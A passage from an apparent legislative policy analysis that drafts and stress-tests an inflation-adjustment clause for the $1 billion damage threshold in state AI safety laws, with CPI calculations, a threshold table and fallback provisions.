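> (h) By January 1, 2031, and every five years after that, the Department shall report on whether to change the damage or casualty threshold. The report must give the damage threshold's share of GDP and its ratio to the federal transportation value of a statistical life. If nominal GDP rises by 40 percent from its 2025 level, or from its level at the last report, the next report is due within six months. A committee of each house shall then hold a hearing and vote on whether to recommend a change.

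The base date is the month California enacted the first of the three laws, so the first adjustment would also make up for inflation since then. New York and Illinois should use the same base, even though they acted later, because otherwise their thresholds would differ from California's. Comparing one September with another avoids seasonal swings, and developers would have more than two months between the release of the index and the change in the threshold.

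The exact description of the index follows the Bureau's advice to drafters. *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index* (Crawford and Stewart, 2012) also recommends deciding in advance what happens if prices fall, as subsection (d) does. The reference base matters because the Bureau sometimes changes which price level it sets to 100, as it did in 1988. Dividing a figure on the new base by one on the old base would give a meaningless threshold.

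### Testing the clause

Consumer prices rose 3.7 percent in the year to September 2026. If they rise by 3 percent a year after that, the clause gives these thresholds:

| From January 1 | Calculation before rounding | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.068 billion | $1.07 billion |
| 2030 | $1.133 billion | $1.13 billion |
| 2032 | $1.202 billion | $1.20 billion |
| 2034 | $1.275 billion | $1.28 billion |
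| 2036 | $1.353 billion | $1.35 billion |

The threshold would lose up to about 6 percent of its real value between adjustments. A yearly update would halve that loss, but developers would have to check their assessments against a new number twice as often.

If a government shutdown left no index for September 2027, the clause would use the August index instead, which gives $1.065 billion and still rounds to $1.07 billion. The next adjustment would start from 2025 again, so it would remove any error. The federal penalty law had no such fallback when Vought cancelled the 2026 adjustments.

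If prices fell by 5 percent after 2028 and then recovered, the threshold would stay at $1.07 billion throughout, instead of rising during the recovery as a federal penalty would. But if prices fell by 1 percent a year for ten years, subsection (d) would leave the threshold worth about 11 percent more in real terms, and the law would cover fewer attacks. The FDIC accepted the same risk because deflation has been rare, and said it might revisit its method if deflation persisted. A legislature that expected AI to push prices down for years could delete the subsection.

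Readers might also miss a published adjustment because the statute would still print $1,000,000,000, as can happen with the outdated figure in the pipeline rule. According to Vought's memo, some agencies have replaced the penalty amounts in their regulations with the formula. This prevents an outdated number, but every reader then has to calculate the current amount. The clause keeps the original amount beside the formula and puts the current amount on the department's website.

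Subsection (g) would matter if an attack continued past New Year's Day, when the threshold changes. Suppose an attack began in December 2027 and had done $1.04 billion of damage by February. The damage would exceed the threshold in force when the attack began but not the new one. Without the subsection, the developer and the attorney general could each choose the date that suited them.

In an economic boom, the formula would not be enough on its own. If output per person grew by 10 percent a year, nominal GDP would rise by 40 percent in less than three years and trigger an early report. At the 6.2 percent nominal growth rate of the third quarter of 2026, a 40 percent rise would take between five and six years, so the scheduled report would usually come first. The committees might still ignore the report, as Congress ignored the Medicare warnings, and no legislature can stop a later one from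 repealing the duty to vote.

The clause would have much less effect if only one state adopted it. By 2036, California's threshold could be $1.35 billion while New York's and Illinois's remained at $1 billion. A developer that wrote one risk framework for all three states would have to use the lowest figure, so California's adjustment would hardly change its plans.
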